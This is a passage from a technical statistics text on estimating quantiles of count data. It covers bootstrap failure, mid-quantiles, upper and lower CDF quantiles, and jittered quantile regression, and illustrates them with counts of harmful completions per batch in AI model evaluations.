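The bootstrap probability that the 95th percentile is at most 3 would vary just as widely between larger samples. In a sample of n batches, the observed share with 3 or fewer harmful completions differs from the true 0.95 by an amount of order 1/√n. The bootstrap shares spread around the observed share by an amount of the same order, so the ratio of the error to the spread does not shrink as n grows. The bootstrap probability is approximately Φ(Z), where Z is the standardised error of the original sample's share and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Since Z is approximately standard normal, Φ(Z) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0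 and 1.

Jentsch and Leucht prove this for the coin. The true probability that the sample median is heads tends to 1/2, while the bootstrap estimate of that probability tends to a random number spread uniformly between 0 and 1. In the limit, the bootstrap is wrong by 25 percentage points on average. Many bootstrap intervals use centring, which treats the differences between the bootstrap estimates and the original estimate as a stand-in for the differences between the original estimate and the truth. With centring, the largest gap between the bootstrap probabilities and the true ones rises to 37.5 points on average, because the original estimate is itself the wrong value half the time. Jentsch and Leucht show that drawing fewer observations than the sample contains (the m-out-of-n bootstrap) fixes the version without centring but not the version with it.

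According to the quantreg documentation, tied outcome values can also send the package's corner-seeking algorithm into an endless loop during a bootstrap. The documented workarounds are to use the other algorithm or add a little noise to the outcomes.

### Quantiles that jump as covariates change

Quantile regression usually assumes that a quantile is a linear function of the covariates. But the ordinary quantile of a count is a whole number, so when a covariate varies continuously, as prompt length nearly does, the quantile can only stay constant or jump. A sloping line doesn't fit this pattern because it passes through fractional values that the quantile never takes.

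The quantiles of a count jump even when the rest of the model is smooth. In a Poisson regression, the mean changes smoothly with the covariates, but Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that the quantiles are not linear in them. The 0.95 quantile of a Poisson count is 2 when the mean is 0.815 and 3 when it is 0.82, so an increase of less than 1% in the mean raises the quantile by one harmful completion. The quantile is still 3 after the mean rises another 66%, to 1.36.

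Discrete covariates do not avoid the problem if there are several. Suppose harmful completions are Poisson with a mean of 0.4 per batch, role-play prompts multiply the mean by 1.5, and a new model version doubles it. The 0.95 quantiles are as follows.

| | Ordinary prompts | Role-play prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2 (mean 0.4) | 2 (mean 0.6) |
| New version | 2 (mean 0.8) | 3 (mean 1.2) |

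Neither the new version nor role-play prompts alone change the quantile, but together they raise it by 1. A linear quantile regression without an interaction term cannot fit all four combinations of version and prompt type. An analyst who added an interaction term might conclude that the new version is especially vulnerable to role-play, although it doubles the mean count for both types of prompt.

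### What a better method can change

The jumps in these tables are in the true quantiles, so an estimator that removes them is estimating something else. With continuous data, a correct 0.9 quantile has exactly 90% of outcomes at or below it, so analysts often test a forecast by checking that share. A correct quantile of a count can cover more than its nominal share. In the running example, the correct 0.9 quantile is 2, which covers 91% of batches, and the correct median is 0, which covers 60%. *Multiscale Sequential Auditing of Quantile Regression with Point Masses* (2026) warns that a monitoring procedure that requires coverage to equal the nominal level exactly can reject a correct forecast of a count.

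Whether the estimator's failure to settle is an error depends on how the quantile is defined. If F(3) is 0.95 and the 0.95 quantile is the smallest qualifying whole number, an estimate of 4 is wrong. But NumPy's documentation defines a quantile as any number x for which P(Y < x) ≤ τ and P(Y ≤ x) ≥ τ, and every number from 3 to 4 satisfies both conditions. Ramachandramurty and Rao argue that all such numbers are equally valid quantiles. They prove that as the sample grows, the estimate eventually stays within or arbitrarily close to this interval, even though it never stops moving between the two ends. Feldman and Tucker (1966), in *Estimation of Non-Unique Quantiles*, had already constructed estimators that converge to the smallest value, but Ramachandramurty and Rao considered them artificial. The ambiguity matters to an evaluator because a team that can handle three harmful completions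 per batch has enough capacity for 95% of batches, but no margin.

The missing error bars, by contrast, are a fault of the methods. Two hundred batches estimate the exceedance probability P(Y > 3) with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and this shrinks with more data in the usual way. The problem arises when the analyst converts probabilities into a count. Chernozhukov and colleagues attribute it to the fact that this conversion isn't smooth. The delta method, the standard technique for carrying an error bar through a calculation, works only when small changes in F produce proportionately small changes in the quantile.

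Statisticians disagree about how to fix this. Machado and Santos Silva (2002), in *Quantiles for counts*, argue that analysts must impose some smoothness artificially, and they do so by altering the data. Ma, Genton and Parzen (2009), in *Asymptotic properties of sample quantiles of discrete distributions*, instead redefine the quantile as a mid-quantile, whose sample estimate again has a normal or nearly normal limiting distribution. Chernozhukov and colleagues object that both approaches change the quantity being estimated, though they concede that this may matter little when the outcome has many possible values. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Upper- and Lower-Quantile Functions with an Emphasis on Discrete Populations*, also accept that a smoothed curve describes a different population, and they choose their curves so that the direction of the difference is known. With harm counts, where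 the choice is often between 3 and 4, that direction determines whether the reported number understates the harm.

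## Interpolated quantile functions

An evaluator can avoid the jumps of the ordinary quantile by replacing the steps of F with a continuous curve and reading the quantile from the curve. Statisticians have proposed several ways to do this. In the running example, these methods give values for the 0.95 quantile ranging from just under 2 to 6.5.

### Interpolating between batches

By default, R and NumPy use the rule that R Documentation's *Sample Quantiles* lists as type 7, one of nine that Hyndman and Fan compared in 1996. It sorts the n counts, places the k-th smallest at the level (k − 1)/(n − 1), and joins neighbouring points with straight lines. With 200 batches, the level 0.95 corresponds to position 1 + 199 × 0.95 = 190.05 in the sorted list. The 190th count is 3 and the 191st is 4, so the quantile is 3 + 0.05 × (4 − 3) = 3.05. At 0.99 the position is 198.01. The 198th count is 6 and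 the 199th is 9, so the quantile is 6 + 0.01 × (9 − 6) = 6.03.

The fraction in 3.05 contains almost no information about the model. At the edge of a step, type 7 always adds 1 − τ of the gap to the next count, so 20,000 batches with the same proportions would also give 3.05. Elsewhere, the two batches it interpolates between usually have the same count, so the result is a whole number. If the table in the running example is the true distribution, type 7 gives a whole number in about 84% of repeat evaluations with 200 batches. It therefore switches between 3 and 4 much as the ordinary quantile does.

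The other continuous rules in the list place the k-th smallest count at slightly different levels. Type 8 uses (k − 1/3)/(n + 1/3) and gives 3.65. Hyndman and Fan recommended it. Hyndman (2004), in *Suggestion for quantile.default()*, sent R's developers a revised function with type 8 as the default, but R kept type 7. A quantile function in Stata uses type 8 by default, under the name "tukey". Two analysts with the same 200 batches could therefore report 3.05 and 3.65 just by using their software's default settings.

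### Interpolating between counts

Tied counts cause fewer problems if the interpolation lines join distinct counts instead of individual batches. At each count y, F jumps from P(Y < y) to F(y). A continuous curve can pass through the bottom, middle or top of that jump.

| Count y | Bottom, P(Y < y) | Middle | Top, F(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.865 | 0.91 |
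| 3 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.9625 | 0.975 |
| 5 | 0.975 | 0.98 | 0.985 |
| 6 | 0.985 | 0.9875 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.99 | 0.9925 | 0.995 |
| 14 | 0.995 | 0.9975 | 1 |

Let H(y) be the height of the chosen curve at count y. If τ lies between H(a) and H(b) for neighbouring counts a and b, the interpolated quantile is

a + (b − a) × (τ − H(a))/(H(b) − H(a)).

Below the lowest point of the curve the quantile is the smallest count, and above the highest point it is the largest.

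The curve through the midpoints gives the mid-quantile. Emanuel Parzen proposed it in 1997, drawing on H. O. Lancaster's 1961 mid-p-value, and Ma and colleagues later derived its large-sample behaviour. The curve passes through 0.93 at a count of 3 and 0.9625 at a count of 4, so the mid-quantile at τ = 0.95 is 3 + 0.02/0.0325 = 3.62.

Chen and colleagues introduced the other two curves. The upper-CDF runs through the tops of the rises and gives the upper-CDF quantile, Q_U. The lower-CDF runs through the bottoms and gives the lower-CDF quantile, Q_L. Q_U is named for the upper curve but is the smaller quantile, because that curve reaches any given level sooner. At 0.95, Q_U is 3 and Q_L is 4. Neither requires interpolation, because 0.95 is both the top of the rise at 3 and the bottom of the rise at 4.

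The next table compares the rules at three levels. It also gives the 0.95 quantile after a reviewer finds one more harmful completion in a batch that had three.

| | τ = 0.95 | τ = 0.95, one more harm | τ = 0.955 | τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quantile | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Type 7 | 3.05 | 4 | 4 | 6.03 |
| Mid-quantile | 3.62 | 3.69 | 3.77 | 7.5 |
| Q_U | 3 | 3.17 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Q_L | 4 | 4.17 | 4.2 | 9 |

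The extra harm moves the ordinary quantile by a whole count and type 7 by almost as much. The other three move by less than a fifth of a count, because they depend on how many batches have each count rather than on which batch is 190th in the list.

The results differ because the data determine F only at whole numbers, and each rule interpolates differently between them. With continuous data, each rise in F is only 1/n high, so the curves nearly coincide. Without ties, Q_U matches type 4 in R's list and the mid-quantile matches type 5. With counts, the rises are large, so the curves differ more. If no count from zero to the maximum is missing from the data, Q_L is exactly one more than Q_U at every level between the share of zeros and the start of the last rise.

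The curves are much further apart at 0.99 because no batch had 7 or 8 harmful completions, so the lines run straight from 6 to 9. If the batch with 9 had 7 instead, the mid-quantile would fall from 7.5 to 6.5 and Q_L from 9 to 7, but the ordinary quantile would still be 6. An interpolated quantile in the upper tail therefore depends heavily on which rare counts happen to appear in the sample.

### What the mid-quantile measures

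Ma and colleagues support the mid-quantile with two small samples, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, which both have an ordinary median of 0. They argue that if the same patterns continued in much larger samples, a sensible median should distinguish them. The mid-quantile at level 0.5 is 1/5 for the first sample and 2/5 for the second. These values are also the sample means, so the mid-quantile distinguishes the samples by measuring something other than the usual median.

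In terms of probabilities, the mid-quantile counts ties at half weight. A count k is above the mid-quantile at level τ, within the range of the curve, when

P(Y > k) + ½P(Y = k) < 1 − τ.

In the running example, the left side is 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 for k = 3 and 0.025 + 0.0125 = 0.0375 for k = 4. Since 1 − τ = 0.05 lies between these values, the mid-quantile is between 3 and 4.

Counting only half the probability of the observed value is useful in hypothesis tests, where counting all of it makes a test too cautious. Wilson and Einbeck (2017), in *Sample quantiles corresponding to mid p-values for zero–modification tests*, tested whether 270 apple shoots included more rootless ones than a standard count model predicts. The observed count of 64 equals the model's ordinary 0.9 quantile but exceeds its 0.9 mid-quantile, which is 63.58. The p-values lead to the same conclusions, since the ordinary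 p-value is 0.101, just above 0.1, and the mid-p-value is 0.087.

Half weights are less useful to a review team. If the team can handle three harmful completions per batch, every batch with four overloads it, so counting only half of those batches doesn't help.

### Curves from a probability model

An analyst who is willing to assume a Poisson distribution can use a smooth curve instead of straight lines. Ilienko (2013), in *Continuous counterparts of Poisson and binomial distributions and their properties*, starts from a known identity. For a Poisson count with mean m and any whole number k above zero,

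P(Y < k) = Γ(k, m)/Γ(k), where Γ(x, m) = ∫ e^(−t) t^(x−1) dt, from t = m to infinity.

Γ(k) is the same integral from zero, and equals (k − 1)! for whole k. The right side of the identity is also defined for fractional k, and Ilienko uses Γ(x, m)/Γ(x) as the distribution function of a continuous Poisson variable. The probability that this variable falls between x and x + 1 is e^(−m)·m^x/Γ(x + 1) for every x ≥ 0, which is the usual Poisson formula with the factorial extended to fractions. Some earlier researchers rescaled that formula and used it as a density, but Ilienko objects that the resulting distribution has little in common with the Poisson.

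At each whole number k, Ilienko's curve passes through P(Y < k), like the lower-CDF. Padellini and Rue (2019), in *Model-aware Quantile Regression for Discrete Data*, shift the curve one unit to the left to build a regression method, so that it passes through F(k), like the upper-CDF. Rounding their continuous quantile up always gives the ordinary quantile. With the running example's mean of 0.815, the 0.95 quantile is just under 3 on Ilienko's curve and just under 2 on theirs.

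These curves cannot correct the Poisson model's poor fit in the upper tail. Padellini and Rue also describe a continuous version of the negative binomial, a count distribution that allows for overdispersion. With the running example's mean and variance, the 0.95 quantile of this continuous version is about 3.5, which rounds up to 4.

### Smoothed quantiles for insurance claims

Insurers face the same problem with the number of claims per policy, because regulators may set the capital an insurer must hold by an upper quantile. Yu, Brazauskas and Zitikis (2023), in *Measuring Discrete Risks on Infinite Domains*, point out that a tiny change in the level can then change the required capital greatly. They build on an estimator that Wang and Hutson proposed in *A fractional order statistic towards defining a smooth quantile function* (2011), which averages all the distinct counts y₁ < y₂ < … <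 y_d:

Q_S(τ) = Σ y_j × [B(F(y_j)) − B(F(y_(j−1)))], with F(y₀) = 0.

B is the distribution function of a beta distribution with parameters (d + 1)τ and (d + 1)(1 − τ). This distribution has mean τ, so counts at levels near τ get most of the weight. The estimate changes smoothly with τ and the data and has a normal limiting distribution.

With few distinct counts, however, the weights spread widely. The running example has only nine, and at τ = 0.95 the single batch with 14 harmful completions gets 24% of the weight. The smoothed 0.95 quantile is 6.5, higher than the ordinary 0.99 quantile. More batches would narrow the weights only if they added new distinct counts, because the spread depends on d, not n.

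For counts with no upper limit, Yu and colleagues first discard values more than k standard deviations from the mean. They suggest an irrational k, such as π or π², so that the cut-off never falls on a whole number. In the running example, a cut-off of π standard deviations removes the batches with 6, 9 and 14 harmful completions and gives a 0.95 quantile of 3.7. A cut-off of π² keeps every batch and gives 5.2. This is less than 6.5 because their version also counts whole numbers that no batch had. On car accident data, their method reduced the variability of estimated tail probabilities by up to 40–60% compared with straight-line interpolation. With harm counts, the choice of k could determine whether the worst batches affect the result.

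### Consistency and error bars

The sample versions of the mid-quantile, Q_U and Q_L are all consistent. As an evaluator adds batches, each converges to its value under the true distribution, even at the edge of a step. This happens because the curves have a positive slope between counts, so a small error in F moves the quantile only slightly and the delta method works again.

Ma and colleagues derive the limiting distribution of the sample mid-quantile. If the true mid-quantile lies a fraction g of the way from count a to count b, its sample version is approximately normal, with variance V/(n·f²), where

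f = (p(a) + p(b))/(2(b − a)),

V = τ(1 − τ) − (1 − g²)·p(a)/4 − (1 − (1 − g)²)·p(b)/4,

and p(y) is the probability of a count of exactly y. This is the formula for continuous data with two changes. The slope of the curve, f, replaces the missing density, and V is a little smaller than τ(1 − τ), which Ma and colleagues attribute to the concentration of probability on a few values.

In the running example at τ = 0.95, a is 3, b is 4 and g is 0.615. The slope is 0.0325 and V is 0.0360, compared with 0.0475 for τ(1 − τ). The standard error is therefore √(0.0360/200)/0.0325 = 0.41. With 2,000 batches it would fall to 0.13, but the standard deviation of the ordinary sample quantile would stay near 0.5.

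The normal approximation is rough with only 200 batches because it requires nearly all estimates to fall on the same straight segment, and about a quarter of them would fall below 3 or above 4, where the slope is different. With 2,000 batches, almost none would fall outside that range.

At a bend in the curve, the estimate has a different slope on each side even in very large samples, so its limiting distribution is a two-piece normal, made of the left half of one bell curve and the right half of a wider or narrower one. The mid-quantile's curve bends at the middle of each rise. At τ = 0.93, for example, the true mid-quantile is exactly 3, and with 200 batches the estimates have a spread of about 0.26 below 3 and 0.51 above it. Q_U and Q_L bend at the edges of the steps, one of which is at τ = 0.95. The spread of Q_U there is about 0.39 below 3 and 0.62 above it. Because the halves are unequal,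 the estimates of Q_U average 3.09 instead of 3, and this bias shrinks only as fast as the spread does.

Simulations support the theory in large samples. In 1,000 simulated samples of 500 Poisson counts with mean 1.5, Ma and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals for the 0.9 mid-quantile contained the true value 94.3% of the time. For Q_U and Q_L, Chen and colleagues found coverage of 94% to 96% with samples of 500 from a distribution on five equally likely values. They used the true distribution to choose between the normal and two-piece formulas, but an evaluator does not know that distribution. For example, a sample with F(3) = 0.95 does not prove that the true curve bends at exactly 0.95.

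The bends also cause problems for the bootstrap. Jentsch and Leucht extend the limit theorems for mid-quantiles to time series, but find that analysts still need the m-out-of-n bootstrap, which draws samples smaller than the original. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Supplementary material for "Upper- and Lower-quantile Functions"*, prove that this bootstrap also works for Q_U and Q_L in the limit, but convergence can be slow. For the median Q_U of the number of heads in three coin flips, which lies at a bend, their 95% bootstrap intervals from samples of 500 covered the true value only 91% to 92% of the time, compared with 94% for the two-piece formula.

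### Coverage

All these limit theorems concern the interpolated quantile itself. An evaluator may instead need a number of harmful completions that 95.5% of batches do not exceed, which the mid-quantile does not guarantee. At τ = 0.955 the mid-quantile is 3.77. Counts are whole numbers, so only batches with three or fewer harmful completions fall at or below this value, and they make up only 95% of batches. More data would not help, because 3.77 is the correct mid-quantile of this distribution.

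The mid-quantile falls short in this way whenever τ is in the lower half of a rise, above the smallest count. The shortfall can be almost half the height of the rise. For levels just below 0.9625, the mid-quantile is still under 4, so an evaluator would expect about 3.75% of batches to exceed it, but 5% do. In the upper half of a rise, the mid-quantile is above the ordinary quantile and covers enough batches. An evaluator can't tell which case applies without knowing the true F. Type 7 also falls short, but here only for levels between 0.950 and 0.955, where it climbs from 3 to 4.

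At least a share τ of batches have Q_L(τ) or fewer harmful completions, because the lower-CDF is never above F. Between two neighbouring counts a and b, F stays flat at F(a), while the lower-CDF climbs from P(Y < a) at a to F(a) at b. The lower-CDF equals τ at Q_L(τ), so F must be at least τ there. If τ is too high for the lower-CDF to reach before its last point, Q_L(τ) is the largest possible count, which no batch exceeds. Similarly, the upper-CDF is never below F from the smallest count upward, so the share of batches strictly below Q_U(τ) is never more than τ.

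For whole counts, this guarantee adds little, because the ordinary quantile also covers at least a share τ by definition. At τ = 0.955, Q_L is 4.2 and the ordinary quantile is 4, and both cover 97.5% of batches. Their coverage differs only at the exact edge of a step, such as τ = 0.95, where Q_L moves up to 4. Q_L's advantage is that it changes gradually with the data and its error is always in a known direction.

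The guarantee holds for the true distribution but not for every sample. Suppose only 94% of a model's batches have three or fewer harmful completions, so the true Q_L(0.95) is above 4. In about 23% of evaluations with 200 batches, the sample Q_L would still be below 4 and cover only 94% of future batches.

### The price in width

Chen and colleagues compared the curves on a related task, estimating a rate from a binomial count. For each candidate rate θ, they calculated a range that should contain the count 95% of the time. The confidence interval consists of every θ whose range contains the observed count. They built the ranges from the 0.025 and 0.975 mid-quantiles in one version, and from Q_U at 0.025 and Q_L at 0.975 in another. They simulated each setting 5,000 times.

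With 50 trials and a true rate of 0.06, the intervals from mid-quantiles contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and those from Q_U and Q_L contained it 99.2% of the time. This difference arises because the mid-quantile range excludes two counts that the other range includes. If a model gives harmful answers 6% of the time, the mid-quantile range for the number of harmful completions out of 50 is 0.02 to 6.83. This excludes zero, which has a probability of 4.5%, and seven, which has a probability of 2.0%. The counts from one to six have a total probability of 92.6%. The range from Q_U and Q_L is 0 to 7.20, which includes zero and seven and has a total probability of 99.1%.

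Coverage with mid-quantiles fell below 95% in four of the eight combinations of sample size and rate. With Q_U and Q_L it was always above 95%, and the results were identical to the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard cautious method. At θ = 0.06, the intervals from Q_U and Q_L had an average width of 0.147, compared with 0.134 for mid-quantiles. Across all eight combinations they were 6% to 10% wider, an increase that Chen and colleagues consider marginal.

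The extra width can be larger for the quantile of a harm count. Chen and colleagues prove that it depends on the gaps between neighbouring possible values and is small when those values are close together. Harm counts are at least one apart, and an upper quantile often falls where the observed counts are sparse. In the running example, planning for Q_L instead of the ordinary quantile would raise the capacity a team needs from three harmful completions per batch to four at the 0.95 level, and from six to nine at 0.99.

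## Quantile regression with added noise

The interpolated quantiles in the previous section describe one group of batches at a time. To relate a count's quantile to covariates such as model version or prompt length, analysts can add random noise to the counts, which statisticians call jittering, and then run ordinary quantile regression. Machado and Santos Silva proposed this method in 2005. Wang (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Count Data with Optimized Jittering*, traces jittering to a 1950 proposal for separating overlapping points on a plot.

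### The steps

1. Add to each count Y an independent random number U, uniform between 0 and 1, to get Z = Y + U. A count of 3 becomes a number between 3 and 4, so ties disappear, but rounding Z down still gives back the count.
2. Assume that the quantile of Z has the form Q_Z(τ | x) = τ + exp(x′β(τ)), where x′β(τ) is short for β₀(τ) + β₁(τ)x₁ + β₂(τ)x₂ + …
3. Replace Z by log(Z − τ) where Z is above τ, and by the logarithm of a small constant ζ, such as 0.00001, where it is not.
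4. Fit a linear quantile regression to the transformed values.
5. Repeat with fresh noise and average the coefficients.
6. Return to counts with Q(τ | x) = ⌈Q_Z(τ | x) − 1⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

The model has τ as its lower limit because Q_Z can't be smaller than τ. If no batch had a harmful completion, Z would equal U, whose τ-quantile is τ. If a share p₀ of batches have no harmful completions and p₀ is above τ, Q_Z is τ/p₀, which is larger than τ. If p₀ is below τ, Q_Z is more than 1.

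Taking logarithms turns the exponential model into a linear one. This works for quantiles, but not for means, because the quantile of log(Z − τ) is log(Q_Z − τ). The logarithm is undefined when Z is at or below τ, but those values lie below the quantile, so replacing them with any other values below it leaves the quantile unchanged.

In the running example, the distribution function of Z is 0.91 at 3 and rises linearly to 0.95 at 4. The 0.95 quantile of Z is therefore 3 + (0.95 − 0.91)/0.04 = 4, and the ordinary quantile is ⌈4 − 1⌉ = 3. The last step subtracts 1 and rounds up because rounding Q_Z down would give 4. Without covariates, the only coefficient is β₀ = log(4 − 0.95) = 1.115.

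Padellini and Rue describe uniform jittering as interpolation. If no count is missing, Q_Z equals the lower-CDF quantile, Q_L, until the last rise. But noise of less than one cannot fill the gap left by a missing count. No batch had 7 or 8 harmful completions, so at τ = 0.99 every number from 7 to 9 is a quantile of Z.

The 0.95 quantile of the 200 batches is also ambiguous. After jittering, the 190th value in ascending order is the largest of the eight jittered 3s, about 3.89 on average, and the 191st is the smallest of the five jittered 4s, about 4.17 on average. Any value from the 190th to the 191st minimises the check loss, so the answer again depends on which one the software returns. The lower end gives a count of 3, but the midpoint often gives 4.

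### What the method gains

Jittering removes the false interaction from the earlier example, in which a new model version doubled a Poisson mean and role-play prompts multiplied it by 1.5. The true values at τ = 0.95 are as follows.

| | Mean | Q_Z | log(Q_Z − 0.95) | Ordinary quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, ordinary prompts | 0.4 | 2.22 | 0.235 | 2 |
| Old version, role-play | 0.6 | 2.73 | 0.575 | 2 |
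| New version, ordinary prompts | 0.8 | 2.98 | 0.709 | 2 |
| New version, role-play | 1.2 | 3.81 | 1.052 | 3 |

The new version raises the logarithm by 0.474 for ordinary prompts and by 0.476 for role-play. A model with no interaction term therefore fits all four cases almost exactly, and the last step returns the correct counts. The fit is slightly worse at 0.9 and 0.99, where the interaction is still small, at about −0.03.

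### Conditions

Machado and Santos Silva proved that the estimated coefficients are consistent and have a normal limiting distribution, provided that the model for Q_Z is correct and at least one covariate is continuous. Winkelmann (2006) explains in *Reforming health care* why a continuous covariate is needed. The distribution function of Z has a corner at every whole number, where its slope changes. With a continuous covariate, the quantile falls exactly on a corner for only a negligible share of observations.

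Many evaluations don't meet this condition because all their covariates are discrete. Prompt length could serve as the continuous covariate, but only if it affects the quantile. If it had no effect, all batches with the same version, language and prompt type would share one value of Q_Z, which might lie on a corner.

The running example has no covariates, and its Q_Z of 4 is at a corner. The density of Z is 0.04 just below 4 and 0.025 just above, so the limiting distribution has the same two-piece shape as that of Q_U at this level. The R code in *Qtools counts* blends the two densities at corners. At exactly 4 it uses the share of jittered values between 3.5 and 4.5, which is about 0.0325. This gives a standard error of 0.47 on both sides, instead of 0.39 below and 0.62 above.

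Even when the conditions hold, the normal distribution applies to the coefficients and Q_Z, not to the count. In the running example, rounding gives a count of 3 if the estimate of Q_Z is just below 4 and a count of 4 if it is just above, with the same probabilities as for the ordinary sample quantile.

### Averaging over noise draws

A single draw of noise makes the answer partly random. At τ = 0.93 in the running example, two analysts with the same 200 batches would get values of Q_Z that vary with a standard deviation of about 0.16, purely because they drew different noise. Averaging the coefficients over r draws reduces this. The variance that *Qtools counts* computes is

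Var(β) ≈ (1/n)·D⁻¹[A/r + (1 − 1/r)B]D⁻¹.

The matrix D measures the density of the transformed outcome at the fitted quantile. A is the variance of each observation's contribution to the fit with one draw of noise, and B is the covariance between its contributions in two draws with the same count. As r grows, A drops out and B remains, so averaging removes the variation from the added noise but not the variation between samples of batches.

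Without covariates, and away from the corners, the formula reduces to

Var(Q_Z) ≈ [τ(1 − τ) − (1 − 1/r)·p·g(1 − g)]/(n·p²),

where p is the probability of the count whose rise contains τ, and g is the fraction of that rise below τ. The noise contributes p·g(1 − g), which is largest in the middle of a tall rise. The table applies the formula to the running example, with levels in the middle of the rises at 0, 3 and 5.

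| τ | Share of variance due to noise, one draw | Standard error, one draw | Standard error, 50 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 71% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.93 | 15% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 0.98 | 13% | 0.99 | 0.93 |

At exactly τ = 0.95, the share is zero in the limit, because whether Z is at most 4 depends only on whether Y is at most 3. Averaging therefore helps little at upper levels, where only more batches can reduce the error substantially.

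Averaging over draws of the noise takes little compute. The function described in R Documentation's *Quantile Regression for Counts* uses 50 draws by default, and Wang recommends between 10 and 50.

### Doctor visits after a German reform

Winkelmann applied the method to a 1997 reform in Germany that raised patients' payments for prescription drugs by six marks per package. The data were 18,683 survey responses from 1996 and 1998 on the number of doctor visits in the previous three months. Some respondents were exempt from the payments, so Winkelmann could compare how visits changed among exempt and non-exempt respondents. The estimated effects at four levels of Z differ from those of a negative binomial regression.

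| τ | Jittering | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −16.3% | −7.4% |
| 0.50 | −9.5% | −8.1% |
| 0.75 | −11.5% | −8.1% |
| 0.90 | −6.9% | −8.1% |

Winkelmann concludes that rare users of health care reacted more strongly to the reform than frequent users. The negative binomial model could hardly have shown this, because its form nearly fixes how the effect varies across quantiles. But the evidence for the difference is weak. The reform's estimated coefficient is −0.23 (standard error 0.13) at the 0.25 quantile and −0.08 (standard error 0.09) at the 0.90 quantile.

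The largest effect is the hardest to interpret as a number of visits, because the estimated 0.25 quantile of the count was zero for 68% of affected respondents before the reform and 73% after it. For people whose quantile stayed at zero, a fall in Q_Z means only that they became more likely to make no visits. Results at the 0.90 level are easier to interpret as visits. For example, with other characteristics at their averages, Q_Z is 5.39 for men and 6.44 for women, which correspond to five and six visits.

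### Noise among the zeros

Chanialidis, Evers and Neocleous (2018), in *Bayesian density regression for count data*, object that the added noise can dominate small counts. When Y is zero, log(Z − τ) can be anything from minus infinity to just below 0, and all of that variation is noise. Winkelmann similarly warns that estimating the 0.1 quantile makes little sense if a third of the counts are zero.

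The objection matters little for the running example at τ = 0.95, even though 60% of batches have no harmful completion. About 114 of those 120 batches get noise below 0.95, so step 3 replaces them all with the same constant. The other six have transformed values below −3, far under the fitted quantile of 1.115. Quantile regression uses only the fact that these batches fall below the fit, so their noise has no effect.

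It becomes serious again when more than 95% of batches have no harmful completion, as they may for a safe model or an easy type of prompt. Q_Z is then τ/p₀, and

log(Q_Z − τ) = log τ + log((1 − p₀)/p₀).

The last term is the log-odds that a batch contains any harm, which logistic regression estimates without added noise. If 97% of batches are harm-free with the old version and 99% with the new one, the version coefficient is −1.12, although both 0.95 quantiles are 0. With the new version, noise would account for about 81% of the variance of Q_Z from a single draw. Averaging over draws would remove most of this noise, but logistic regression would be simpler.

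If a version produces no harm, the version coefficient depends on the constant ζ. Suppose the running example is the old version, and 200 batches with the new version contain no harmful completions. The 0.95 quantile of the new version's noise is below 0.95 in roughly half of the draws, and in those draws the fitted value is log ζ. The averaged version coefficient is about −9 with ζ = 10⁻⁵ and about −15 with ζ = 10⁻¹⁰. The estimated count is zero for both values of ζ, so an evaluator can report the count but not the coefficient.

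### Crossing curves

The analyst fits each level separately, so the estimated 0.99 quantile can fall below the estimated 0.95 quantile, which is impossible for the true quantiles. Suppose x is prompt length in thousands of tokens, and the fitted exponents are 1.1 + 0.5x at τ = 0.95 and 1.8 + 0.1x at τ = 0.99. For very short prompts, the estimated 0.95 and 0.99 quantiles are 3 and 7 harmful completions. At 2,000 tokens, they are 9 and 8.

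In two simulations by Chanialidis and colleagues, jittering produced crossing curves in almost every case, except with 500 observations. They compared it with their own method, which estimates the distribution of the count and takes all the quantiles from it, so the curves cannot cross. With 100 binomial counts, the average error of the estimated quantiles was 0.28 for their method, 0.85 for linear jittering and 0.51 for jittering with flexible curves. With 500 counts, the errors were 0.24, 0.48 and 0.30. With only 20 binomial counts, linear jittering was slightly better than their method.

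These errors can affect any quantile level, but crossing is likely to be a particular problem at upper levels. With 200 batches, only about ten lie above the 0.95 curve and two above the 0.99 curve, so one or two unusual batches can tilt a curve. Crossing is most likely at covariate values with few observations. If all covariates are discrete and the model includes every interaction, each combination of covariate values has its own quantiles, which cannot cross apart from small errors due to the noise. Rounding down can hide a small crossing, since 4.8 and 4.6 both become 4.

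### What the coefficients describe

The coefficients describe Z rather than Y. Winkelmann notes that a covariate with no effect on Q_Z has no effect on the count's quantile either, but an effect on Q_Z may be too small to change the count's quantile. In the Poisson table above, the new version raises Q_Z from 2.22 to 2.98 for ordinary prompts, while the count's quantile stays at 2. The coefficients also aren't proportional effects on Q_Z, because the model adds τ after taking the exponential. The version coefficient of about 0.475 means that the new version multiplies Q_Z − τ by 1.61. It multiplies Q_Z by only 1.35 for ordinary prompts, and it doubles the mean.

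This matters most for error bars. In simulations by Chernozhukov and colleagues, confidence bands based on jittering contained the true differences between two groups' count quantiles less often than intended, and for many distributions never contained them. The noise spreads each jump over a range of quantile levels, so the method understates the variance where the quantile jumps and overstates it where the quantile is flat. Chernozhukov and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not contradict Machado and Santos Silva, whose theory treats the smoothed quantile as the true one. Geraci and Farcomeni also note that jittering and mid-quantile regression generally estimate different quantities.

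At upper levels, Q_Z is still never below the ordinary quantile and exceeds it by at most one. For a quantile of 50 harmful completions, this gap is at most 2%. In the running example, it is the difference between 3 and 4, so evaluators should convert predictions back to counts before comparing versions.

### Other kinds of noise and Bayesian versions

Wang replaces uniform noise with noise from a beta or Tweedie distribution, whose shape the analyst can adjust. The model's lower limit then becomes the τ-quantile of the noise. To choose the shape, Wang treats the noise as missing data and looks for the parameters that make the jittered counts most likely under an asymmetric Laplace distribution. Maximising this likelihood is equivalent to minimising the check loss. Wang reports much better estimates than with uniform noise in small and moderate samples (200 and 500 observations in the simulations).

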